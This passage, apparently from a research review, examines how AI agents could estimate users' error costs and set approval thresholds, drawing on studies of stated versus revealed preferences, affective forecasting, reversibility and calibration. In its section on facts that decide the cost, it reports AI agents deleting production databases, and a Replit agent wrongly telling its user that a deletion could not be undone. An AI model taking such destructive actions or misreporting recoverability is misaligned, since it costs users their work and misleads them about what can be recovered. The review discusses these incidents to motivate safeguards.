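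PATH predicts new users' permissions from their background and other people's decisions. Cui and colleagues trained it on 150 of Wu and colleagues' participants and 500 invented ones, and tested it on another 51. It ranked a permission that people had granted permanently above one that they hadn't about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another method that respects the same links did equally well. Someone's age, education and attitude to privacy seem to be a poor substitute for a few of her own decisions.

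Cui and colleagues also identify an error that remains however many users supply data. It occurs when the chance of recording a decision depends on what the decision would have been. For example, an assistant that asks only about doubtful invoices will record a much higher rate of refusals than if it asked about all invoices. If users ignore the requests that worry them most, the record will make them look more permissive than they are. Users who switch off all prompts leave no answers to learn from.

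### Borrowing from other people

A new user has made few decisions, so an agent has to start from what it knows about others. A simple method is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (her own figure) + (1 − w) × (other people's average)

The weight w is n/(n + s), where n is the number of informative decisions she has made and the other people's average counts as much as s of her decisions. To calculate s, divide the variance of a single person's decisions by the variance between people. When her decisions are noisier or people are more alike, s is larger, and the agent should rely on the others for longer before her own decisions dominate.

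Cost ratios can differ by factors of ten or more, so it makes sense to average their logarithms. Suppose other people's cost ratio for a misdirected invoice averages 100, but the freelancer's true ratio is 1,000 because she has one very demanding client. Suppose also that her own decisions indicate the true ratio, and that s is 4.

| Her informative decisions | Weight on her own figure | Estimated cost ratio | Threshold |
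|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 215 | 0.995 |
| 8 | 2/3 | 464 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 5/6 | 681 | 0.9985 |

The correct threshold for her is 0.999, which allows a 1-in-1,000 chance of error. After two decisions, the assistant would still accept a 1-in-215 chance without asking, almost five times too high. For a person with ordinary costs, it would have had a good estimate from the first day. Borrowing from other users' data reduces the average estimation error across all users but increases it for unusual ones. Unread approvals make this worse because they add to n without adding any information about her.

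Wu and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. Predictions were 97.6% accurate on average for the best-predicted fifth of participants and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. Some gap is inevitable when people are sorted by accuracy, but the recommendations borrowed from similar users were also wrong more often for the worst-predicted fifth (10.5% of the time, compared with 0.5%), and the model tended to follow them even when they were wrong. For one participant, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, the predictions were right only 49% of the time.

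An agent that asks only when a question is worthwhile on average may never discover that a user is unusual. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model a population with two groups that have opposite tastes, where being asked a question is as bad for a user as one wrong guess. Suppose that 90% of users belong to the majority, everyone in a group has the same tastes, and the system has three preferences to fill in. Following the majority without asking produces 0.3 wrong guesses per user on average, which is less bad than asking one question, but the system gets all three preferences wrong for every minority user. With thirty preferences, guessing would average three errors per user, so a single question that reveals the user's group would be worthwhile.

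Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and treated each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking about four kinds gave the highest average benefit. When the researchers gave more weight to the users whom the system served worst, the best number rose to nine and then to ten. In the theoretical model, however, the best number eventually fell again as that weight became extreme.

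An assistant has the most reason to ask a user about error costs where people disagree most. Wu and colleagues' participants were split almost evenly on sharing account credentials but nearly unanimous on sharing their music listening history. An assistant could safely use other people's answer about listening history for a new user, but it should ask her about credentials.

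## Where do stated and revealed costs disagree, and which should an agent follow?

Suppose the freelance designer tells her assistant never to delete her files, then approves every deletion it proposes. Her rule suggests that a wrong deletion would cost her far more than her approvals imply. Real users contradict themselves similarly, and some of the clearest evidence comes from Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant.

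### Rules that hand the decision back

Yan recruited the 113 participants in the United States and preregistered the main analyses. Seven of the 18 actions the participants supervised went beyond the day's tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

Thirty-four people approved or refused each action. For another 44, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the person. The remaining 35 wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

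| Design | Excessive actions that went ahead | Excessive actions approved when shown | Requests per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 40% | 40% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Review by an AI model | 46% | 46% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 60% | 67% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Rules written in advance offered the weakest protection. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the excess than approval of every action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the AI review, but that difference could be due to chance once Yan allowed for the number of comparisons.

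The rules were weak because most of them only required the agent to ask first. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, the people who had written them were asked about 199 excessive actions and approved 133 (66.8%). Only 15 excessive actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. Before the day began, everyone had answered two questions about imagined actions in each category. In 66 of the 140 cases, the rule-writer had given two different answers, so a single firm rule would have been wrong for one of them. The firm "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required.

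People also went against their own earlier answers. The rule-writers received 56 requests for excessive actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take. They approved 24 of these requests, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one.

No real money, messages or files were at stake, so people may have approved more freely than they would at home. The study also has only one author. Yan recruited people at random at first, but later added people only to the rule-writing group. The gap between the rules and approval of every action was already 25.0 points in the initial random sample, which had only 16 rule-writers, so the later recruits did not create it.

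The experiment can't show that writing rules makes people more permissive, because the designs it compared also differed in when people decided and how many requests they saw. The 67% approval rate partly reflects selection, since anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no requests from it. Selection doesn't explain why a larger share of excessive actions went ahead, because that figure covers all seven actions for everyone.

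### Other tests of words against choices

People say they want to keep control of what an agent does. The 289 US adults surveyed for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* were often happy for AI to do much of a task, but wanted to keep oversight, approval or the final decision.

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, looked for similar caution in behaviour by having 73 students complete 16 tasks in a program for managing a website. Twenty-three students had no AI assistant, 25 could use one if they liked, and 25 had instructions to rely on it as much as possible. Those with an assistant sent it an average of 0.386 messages per deletion and 0.250 per update, although the researchers had expected students to hand over fewer deletions than safer tasks. The differences between types of task could be due to chance (p = 0.086), and about half the variation in use of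 the assistant was between people.

This is weak evidence that people consider deletions harmless. The tasks told the students to delete things, the records were not their own, and a count of messages doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked the result. Dizon and colleagues call the finding on risk inconclusive. They still recommend previews, confirmations and ways to undo an agent's actions, because designers can't rely on users to avoid risky requests.

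*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the paired regret ratings described earlier agree with people's choices. The 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, considered six imagined cases involving a blood clot in the lung or leukaemia. They rated their regret over a missed treatment and over an unnecessary one, and said whether they would treat the patient. The threshold calculated from a participant's ratings agreed with the decision between 56% and 93% of the time, depending on the case.

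Over all 246 decisions, agreement was 76%. Predicting the most popular choice in each case would have matched 82%, though nobody could know that choice beforehand. A threshold that combined the regret ratings with published evidence on benefits and harms matched 85%, while one based on the published evidence alone matched 68%. But both the decisions and the ratings were hypothetical, so the study tested whether people's answers were consistent with each other, not whether regret ratings predict how physicians treat real patients.

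The most direct comparison of stated and revealed preferences for AI agents is Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), which used real money. In the study, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 new choices. An agent given only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an agent given only the instructions and 65% for an agent given no information about the person. Two earlier choices from the more informative pairs were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

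Much of the gap came from how people wrote their instructions. When a language model wrote the instructions from a person's choices, an agent following them predicted 73% of the new choices. Past choices worked better for 46% of people, and instructions for 28%. Among people for whom the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% picked the more accurate one, which was not reliably better than guessing. An agent therefore can't rely on users to tell it whether to follow their instructions or their past choices.

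The participants in this experiment made a few careful choices with the odds in front of them, so their choices are much better evidence than those of someone clicking through her fiftieth permission request.

### Why the two disagree

*Hypothetical bias* is the gap between the answers people give when nothing depends on them and the choices they make when something does. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reports that statistical reviews have found it inflates stated prices by a factor of between 1.2 and 3.13. The low figure comes from *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020), which combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. They overstated more for expensive products. The overstatement was also about 10 percentage points larger when researchers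 inferred the price from choices than when they asked for it directly, although many marketing researchers had expected the opposite.

If the freelancer's $50 estimate for a misdirected invoice is 21% too high, the true cost is about $41 and her threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.988. If the estimate is too high by a factor of 3.13, the cost is $16 and the threshold is 0.969. These figures only illustrate how large the problem could be, since the studies measured what people would pay for things they wanted, not what they would lose from an agent's mistakes.

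Asking people for cost ratios may be safer than asking them for prices. Haghani and colleagues found that many experiments overstated how much people would pay in total, or how many would buy at all, but not the rate at which people traded one feature for another. The cost ratio is such a rate, which is a reason to ask the freelancer how many questions she would answer to avoid one mistake, rather than how much she would pay.

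The bias can also make people sound less cautious than they are. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report from Rethink Priorities, describes an experiment by Holt and Laury in which people avoided risk more when gambles paid real money. Higher stakes made them more cautious when the money was real but not when it was imaginary. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* gives a theoretical reason to expect intentions to predict behaviour less well when personal risk is high. Stated costs may therefore be least reliable for the most serious mistakes.

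Inattention pushes the other way, because unread approvals make mistakes look cheaper than they are.

The user may also have changed her mind about how often the agent is wrong, rather than how much a mistake would cost her. Suppose the freelancer would lose $1 by refusing a deletion. If she bans deletions because she thinks 5% of them would be wrong, a mistake must cost her more than $20. If she approves them a month later because she now thinks only 0.1% would be wrong, a mistake must cost her less than $1,000. A cost of $200 fits both decisions. The agent should raise its estimate that it is right when it has a good record, but if it also lowered C, the cost of a mistake, it would count that record twice.

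Sometimes the advance question and the later request describe different things. Yan's advance question was about permanently deleting an old record "that you didn't ask it to touch". The request during the day was to permanently delete an old work timesheet, with no reminder that the user hadn't asked for this. Of the 29 rule-writers who saw the request, 17 approved it. Some may have pictured a more valuable record when they answered the advance question, and others may have overlooked that they hadn't asked for the deletion.

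People also change their minds. A user who has seen several deletions go well may decide her original rule was too strict, and her new decision should then replace it. But an approval doesn't show that she has reconsidered the rule, and Yan's data can't show why people departed from their earlier answers.

### Conduct, considered statements or both

An agent has reason to follow a user's conduct over their stated costs because conduct involves real files and clients, including details the user would never think to mention. Ellis and Huang's results support this when the user chooses carefully. Clatterbuck and colleagues also rank observed behaviour above hypothetical choices as evidence of how people treat risk, although they note that a record of behaviour may leave out the options a person rejected.

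*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) describes a party guest who keeps eating chips while hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour will refill it. The paper treats the guest's long-run wishes as the real preferences and the impulse as an obstacle to them. On this view, an agent should give more weight to what a user says after some thought than to a quick click. But more thought doesn't tell the user how often a deletion will go wrong or what the loss would feel like, and many people find their preferences hard to put into words.

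Clatterbuck and colleagues ask the related question of whose attitude to risk an agent should have. A *proxy agent* copies its user's attitude, as a personal representative might. The developer of an *off-the-shelf tool* sets or limits its attitude, and the user chooses from a small range, much as savers choose between cautious and aggressive investment funds. An attitude to risk describes how heavily someone weighs bad outcomes compared with their average effect, which is different from an error cost. But it changes the threshold in the same way, because a user who especially dislikes a small chance of disaster should have a higher C.

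Clatterbuck and colleagues favour the tool, partly because a proxy would copy reckless users and partly because the evidence needed to build a good proxy is poor. They think people's memories of particular past decisions are often inaccurate, and data about whole populations is useful mainly for setting defaults. Broad self-descriptions are more reliable. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, a simple question about willingness to take risks measured people's general tendencies fairly reliably. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on hypothetical gambles, because different methods can give different answers about which of two people is more cautious. This is a serious objection to the standard gambles described earlier, but a weaker one to asking how many questions a user would answer to avoid one mistake, since that question involves no odds.

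One proposal is to ask each user to rate her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and use the answer to place her in one of five classes. The agent would then adjust to her behaviour separately in each area of life, so that her taking risks with flights would not lead it to take risks with her health. The proposal includes a prediction that this may work better than learning from data alone, but no test of it.

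A third position treats statements and conduct as two imperfect measurements of the same cost. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) treats behaviour this way by modelling what a person doesn't know and how her plans can fail. In one of its experiments, a character went to a doughnut shop more often than to a vegetarian café, but once avoided the doughnut shop in a way that looked like resisting temptation. Most human observers concluded that the character preferred the café, and so did the model.

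To decide between stated and revealed costs, an agent needs to know how often each one misleads. Language models already weigh the two without this information. Ellis and Huang gave models both a person's instructions and her past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. A user's written rule may therefore carry more weight with one company's model than with another's, without her being told.

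### Twenty approvals after "never delete"

Suppose the freelancer told her assistant in the first week never to delete files. The software recorded this as a preference but didn't enforce it, and she has since approved all 20 deletions the assistant proposed. If the software had enforced her rule, the assistant would not have proposed any deletions, and there would have been no sign that the rule might be wrong.

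These figures are invented. A wrong deletion costs her either $10 or $1,000, and the two are equally likely before any evidence. Each correct deletion saves her $1 of tidying, and a question costs her 50 cents. The assistant is 99% sure that the next deletion is right.

An assistant that infers the cost of a mistake from her approvals assumes that she reads every request. Suppose a careful reader would approve 98% of such requests if a mistake cost $10 and 80% if it cost $1,000. After 20 approvals in a row, the assistant puts the chance that a mistake costs $1,000 at 1.7%. The expected cost is then about $27 and the threshold is 0.981, so the assistant deletes the file without asking. If she hasn't been reading the requests and a mistake costs $1,000, each such deletion costs her $10 on average.

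An assistant that follows her statement leaves the file alone and doesn't ask. This costs her 99 cents on average because the tidying doesn't get done. The loss is small, but it recurs with every file, even if she made the rule as a precaution and no longer cares about it.

A proxy agent that copied her approvals would delete the file too. A tool that always asked before deleting a file would protect her only if she read the requests. Moving her to a more risk-tolerant class because of her behaviour would have the same weakness as copying her approvals, unless the assistant had checked that she was paying attention.

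Suppose the assistant also assumes that 80% of people with the high cost would say "never delete", compared with 20% of those with the low cost, and that 30% of all users approve everything unread. Combining the evidence then gives a 62% chance that she has the high cost, and an expected cost of about $620 per mistake. Because she has approved every request, the chance that she approves them unread also rises from 30% to 75%.

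| What the assistant does next | Average cost to her |
|---|---|
| Deletes the file without asking | $6.20 |
| Asks her to approve the deletion | $6.52 |
| Leaves the file where it is | $0.99 |

Asking is the worst option because she would probably approve a mistake without noticing it. Even if only one user in 50 approved everything unread, leaving the file alone would still be the cheapest option, at 99 cents compared with $1.50 for asking and $1.65 for going ahead.

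So the combined approach leads to the same immediate action as her rule, but it also gives the assistant a reason to ask about the rule. The assistant could point out that she has approved 20 deletions despite telling it never to delete files, and ask which files she meant. She might reply that she was thinking of client folders and doesn't mind losing duplicates, or that she hasn't been reading the requests. There is a 38% chance she will confirm that mistakes would cost her only $10, in which case the assistant can delete such files without asking and save her 89 cents each time. A question that she reads and answers accurately would therefore pay for itself, on average, after two deletions.

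## Can people say in advance what an irreversible mistake would cost?

The freelance designer has probably never lost a project folder, so if her assistant asks what a wrong deletion would cost, she has to imagine it. She can't refine her estimate by trial and error. Her answer could be wrong because she doesn't know the facts that determine the cost, because she mispredicts how she would feel, or because she had no preference until the assistant asked.

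### Facts that decide the cost

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series due to start on 22 November. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, writes that the claim came from unnamed sources, who said the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, denies this. According to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, TV4 investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup. The loss of the edit itself is undisputed. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost. The raw footage survived, but the season has to be recut and won't air until 2027.

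The loss was severe because the backup failed, regardless of who deleted the edit. With a working backup, the same deletion might have meant losing an afternoon. A producer who believed the backup worked would have estimated a loss of about that size and been wrong by a factor of several hundred.

Missing facts can also make a mistake look worse than it is. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that the hosting provider, Railway, first indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups, but then restored the data, apparently in full. According to Railway's explanation in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen, but Railway kept other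 copies off-site.

The founder whose database a Replit agent deleted also misjudged the damage, even after it had happened. He believed the agent's message that it couldn't undo the deletion, but The Stack found a rollback feature described in the product's introductory documentation. LatestLY quotes his later post saying that the rollback had worked.

But someone can check such facts beforehand, and often the agent can do it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state must exist, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. The television company failed the first condition because it had no full record of its edit, and PocketOS failed the second because it needed Railway's staff. An invoice that has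 reached the wrong client fails the third, however good the freelancer's backups are.

Before proposing to delete a folder, an assistant could look for a second copy and try restoring a file from it. This could miss copies that only the freelancer knows about, such as final designs kept by a client, so the assistant could also ask her whether anyone else has a copy. She can answer that question, and her answer would be more informative than a price based on a backup she has never tested.

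### Predicting how a loss will feel

Part of the cost of a mistake is distress, so estimating that cost in advance involves *affective forecasting*, the prediction of one's own future feelings. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) compared such predictions with reports from people who had been through the event. In one study, 194 students who had never had a romantic breakup predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be in general two months after one. In another, 33 assistant professors predicted how happy they would be after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent post.

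| Event | Average prediction | Average report from people who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup, about two months on | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Tenure refused, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure refused, next five years | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Tenure granted, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |

The students who had been through a recent breakup were about as happy as those who never had (5.27). Predictions about good events were more accurate. Single students expected their happiness to be 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students in relationships reported between 5.71 and 5.91.

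Gilbert and colleagues argue that people recover from bad events partly by explaining them away and finding consolations, and that they don't foresee this because they barely notice themselves doing it. People also focus on the event and forget what else will be going on in their lives.

The studies have limits. One group made the predictions and another reported the outcomes. Some of the students may have ended their relationships themselves, which probably hurts less. The figure for the first five years after being denied tenure comes from only seven people.

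Later studies of illness had similar results. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review, describes a study by Riis and colleagues of kidney patients on dialysis. On a mood scale from −2 to +2, the patients averaged 0.7 and healthy people 0.8, but healthy people predicted that their own mood would be −0.4 if they were patients. The review also cites a study of people who had surgery to reroute the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Those with a permanent opening were more satisfied with their lives than those whose opening could be reversed, possibly because people adapt better to what they can't change. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a loss hurts more just because it is permanent.

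A user who estimates the cost of a serious mistake by imagining her distress will often overestimate it. But people don't always overestimate their feelings. The Happier Lives Institute reports that Americans predicted the intensity of their feelings about the September 11th attacks very accurately, up to seven years ahead. It also cites evidence that people tend to underestimate their reactions to events that seem minor or distant. If the freelancer overestimates her distress at losing a folder and underestimates her annoyance at being asked a question, both errors raise her cost ratio, and the assistant will ask too often.

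Overestimating distress matters more when distress is a larger share of the cost. Suppose, with invented shares, that $1,000 of the $5,000 for a deleted folder is distress and the rest is rebuilding. Getting used to the loss doesn't give her back the weeks she spent rebuilding. If she has overestimated the distress by a factor of two, the true cost is $4,500, and the largest chance of error she should accept rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,000. If $40 of the $50 for a misdirected invoice is embarrassment, halving that lowers the cost to $30 and her threshold from 0.99 to 0.983.

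The review recommends asking people who live with a condition instead of people who imagine it. A developer could ask users who have lost files how long the repair took and what they paid for it, and use the answers to set defaults. But people also misremember their experiences. After a transplant, kidney patients remembered their earlier quality of life as much worse than they had rated it at the time. Invoices and logged hours would therefore be better evidence than users' recollections.

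### Preferences that form during the question

Even a user with all the facts and a good sense of her own feelings may have no figure in mind for the harm before the assistant asks. Psychologists who study *preference construction* argue that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question makes prominent.

In the classic study, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. For example, one bet might give a 99% chance of winning $4 and the other a one-in-three chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. People seem to focus more on the amount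 at stake when they name a price, and more on the odds when they choose. The economists Grether and Plott (1979) suspected that weak incentives or confusion explained the result, but they found that it persisted when people played for real money.

The freelancer could contradict herself in the same way. She might name a higher price for removing a rare, expensive mistake than for removing a common, cheap one, yet prefer an assistant that makes the rare mistake to one that makes the common mistake. An agent that asked only for her prices, or only which assistant she preferred, would not detect the conflict.

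Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed that an irrelevant number can shift the price people put on something. They asked business students whether they would buy various products for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top half named prices 57% to 107% higher than the others. In another experiment, closer to the cost of an interruption, people heard an unpleasant noise and considered whether they would listen to it again for a set sum, which was 10 cents for some and 50 cents for others. They then said how much they would need to be paid to hear more of it. The average was about 40 cents among those who had considered 10 cents and about 60 among those who had considered 50.

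In both groups, though, people wanted more money for longer noises, so their prices were in a sensible order even though the level was partly arbitrary. This is somewhat reassuring if an agent needs only a cost ratio, since a starting number that raised both prices by half would leave the ratio unchanged. But the experiment compared different lengths of the same annoyance, and didn't test whether people can consistently compare a lost folder with an interruption.

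The anchoring effect may also be smaller than it first appeared. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure and found very weak effects with common products and none with simple lotteries.

Another reply comes from Plott (1996), who argued that people discover stable preferences by repeating a decision and seeing the results. This may well hold for interruptions, which the freelancer experiences every day, so her estimate of the asking cost should improve. It helps little with irreversible mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a project, because few people make them often enough to learn how much the loss matters to them.

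### Which actions people want to approve

People may still be able to tell an agent something useful about irreversible mistakes without putting a number on how bad they would be. The participants in the cancer-test study by Ali and colleagues all knew which error was worse, though none could say with full confidence by how much. Pochampally and colleagues collected ratings from 20 students on scales from 1 to 5, and the results suggest that users distinguish between kinds of action with similar clarity.

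| Task | Trust in the agent | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students' wish to be asked was reliably stronger for the email than for any other task, and their trust in the agent was reliably lower for the email than for any other task except the schedule. The assignment check had higher stakes, but students could look at the agent's answer before submitting anything, whereas they couldn't take back the email and somebody else would read it.

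All 20 students said the missing confirmation was the riskiest part of the email task, and 18 wanted a preview, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student said they had told the agent to send the email but still expected it to pause. This is the delegation regret described earlier. A milder form appeared when the agent saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it, which surprised eight students.

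The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks (3.70), so some of the distrust may have come from the email's quality. The task differed from the others in several ways, so the study can't show how much of the distrust came from the email being hard to undo and how much from it being visible to others. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. The participants were all computer science undergraduates at one university, and none had used a comparable agent before. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical users to be more cautious, but they didn't test any.

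The students also gave their ratings after seeing what the agent did, so the study is only indirect evidence about what people can say beforehand. Its most direct evidence comes from before the tasks, when 15 of the 20 listed security and unintended actions among their concerns. Yan's participants did write their rules in advance, but they mostly chose "ask", which put off the decision.

This evidence favours asking users in advance which actions they could not undo and which ones other people would see. Because these questions are about the action, a user can answer them without predicting her feelings or inventing a price. An agent can use the answers to decide where to be careful, but not to determine whether a mistake is 100 or 10,000 times as bad as asking the user a question.

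### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Users can be wrong about what they can undo, as the Replit founder was, so researchers have tried to classify actions for them. They often start from automated planning, where an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state (*POLAR*, 2026). *POLAR* describes a system that works out that sequence before the agent acts and shows it to whoever must approve the action. Seeing "restore from Tuesday's backup" would help the freelancer judge a deletion much better than seeing the word "delete".

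*Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the share of reversible actions in a task as fixed by the agent's tools and known before the task begins. Work by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this is too simple. They began with three categories, for actions a user can reverse instantly, in several steps, or only with outside help. Their workshop participants found these inadequate and added time limits, stages after which reversal gets harder, and traces that remain afterwards, such as a notification somebody has already read. Participants also noted that an action's effect can depend on outside circumstances. For example, logging into a bank from abroad may trigger a security check.

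Language models can only partly apply such a taxonomy. Zhang and colleagues tested several on 250 recorded sequences of phone actions they had collected and 1,319 from existing datasets. Models given the taxonomy were better at predicting how much control people would want over an action, but they tended to overestimate the action's impact and were unreliable on the subtler categories.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes. They put 333 (62%) in the lowest class, mostly tools that only read information, and 115 (21%) in the highest, which includes any tool that discloses information to outsiders. If these labels are roughly right, a developer can skip questions about irreversible damage for most tools.

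The labels are drafts, and one of the paper's two authors reviewed a sample with help from an AI model. Of the 148 ratings he approved, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. So even specialists can't reliably classify a tool from its description, because the classification depends on how a particular person uses it.

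The same paper tested some recovery methods. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased changes someone else had made since. Merging the two versions kept both sets of changes when they affected separate paragraphs, and stopped for a decision when they overlapped. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their files, the documented way of undoing a saved change failed to restore everything if a merge was in progress. A reversible action can therefore become irreversible once a colleague has opened the file.

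Classifying actions didn't reduce the number of questions either. In 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, Waghmare and Sufi's rules would have required the agent to ask 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes.

### Waiting, backups and undo

An agent can sometimes avoid having to estimate the cost of an irreversible mistake by keeping the action reversible until it knows more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area now or preserve it and decide later, when new information might show that preservation was better. Because development could not be undone, they showed that even a planner who cares only about average results should count the lost flexibility as a cost of developing now. Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published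 the same year, similarly showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. The extra value of waiting that comes from being able to use what one learns is called *quasi-option value*.

Suppose that deleting an old folder would gain the freelancer $1, but there is a 2% chance that she will turn out to need it and lose $40. These figures are invented. Deleting it now is worth, on average:

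$1 − 0.02 × $40 = $0.20

Suppose instead that the assistant waits a month, which costs her 20 cents in clutter and storage, and that by then she will know whether she needs the folder. It deletes the folder only if she doesn't, so waiting is worth:

0.98 × $1 − $0.20 = $0.78

If the assistant learned nothing during the month, it would face the same decision, worth 20 cents, after spending 20 cents to wait, so waiting would be worth nothing. The whole 78 cents is therefore quasi-option value, the value that comes from being able to learn.

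Waiting is worth 78 cents whether the loss would be $40 or $40,000, because the assistant never deletes a folder that the freelancer needs. Waiting is better than deleting at once whenever the loss would be more than $11. She therefore only has to say whether losing the folder when she needed it would cost her more than $11, without putting an exact price on it. For anything she made herself, the answer is probably obvious.

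A month won't always reveal the need. If it did so only nine times in ten, there would be a 0.2% chance of deleting a folder she needs, and the best choice would again depend on the loss:

| Loss if she needed the folder | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about $12 | Delete it now |
| About $12 to $390 | Wait a month, then delete it if no need has come up |
| Above about $390 | Leave it alone |

Here the assistant has to place the loss in one of three wide ranges. She may need tax records only once a year, so the assistant would learn much less about them in a month, and it should wait longer or leave them where they are.

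A reliable backup also reduces the need for elicitation, because it narrows the range of what a mistake would cost on average. Suppose losing a project folder would cost the freelancer somewhere between $2,500 and $10,000, and she can't say where. If a backup would restore it 99.9% of the time for $10 of her effort, a wrong deletion costs between about $12 and $20 on average. The high estimate is now less than twice the low one, instead of four times. If the backup works only 95% of the time, the average is between about $135 and $510, and the high estimate is again almost four times the low one. Testing the backup may therefore help her more than answering another question about how much the folder matters.

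Railway made a change of this kind after the PocketOS deletion. Its control panel already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, but requests from other software took effect immediately, and the agent had sent its request that way. Abdelwahab reports that the delay now applies to both kinds of request. An undo feature protects a user only if it covers the route her agent takes and she notices the mistake in time. Some users in the file incidents collected by Zhong and colleagues did not notice in time.

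*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the ability to roll back external effects such as payments and deletions was especially rare. A backup also doesn't help once a client has read an invoice. The assistant could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, which would give the freelancer time to catch a wrong address if she was looking. It can't delay a reply that a client needs immediately, so for urgent messages it still needs an estimate of what a mistake would cost. If the estimate is too low, the assistant will send them too freely.

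## How is an agent's threshold set and checked once costs have been estimated?

Suppose the freelance designer's answers show that a misdirected invoice is 100 times as bad for her as a question, so her assistant's threshold should be 0.99. This threshold protects her only if the assistant's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 99% of the invoices it rates at 99% are right. Calibrating the probabilities and matching the threshold to her cost ratio are separate tasks, and both are necessary for the assistant to act at the right times.

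In this invented example, half of her invoices are routine and half are unusual. The assistant gets 99.8% of the routine ones right and 95% of the unusual ones. It should send the routine invoices and ask about the unusual ones.

| Stated probabilities (routine, unusual) | Threshold | What it does with unusual invoices | Cost per 100 invoices of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (99.9%, 99.2%) | 0.99 | Sends them | $260 |
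| Calibrated (99.8%, 95%) | 0.90 | Sends them | $260 |
| Calibrated (99.8%, 95%) | 0.99 | Asks about them | $60 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that overconfidence by a constant amount lowers the effective threshold by that amount. If every stated probability is four percentage points too high, a threshold of 0.99 works like one of 0.95. A developer could sometimes compensate by raising the threshold, but only if the bias is the same for every kind of action.

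### The thresholds models already have

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on five sets of recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer rated higher, and whom people would save in a driverless-car crash. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person.

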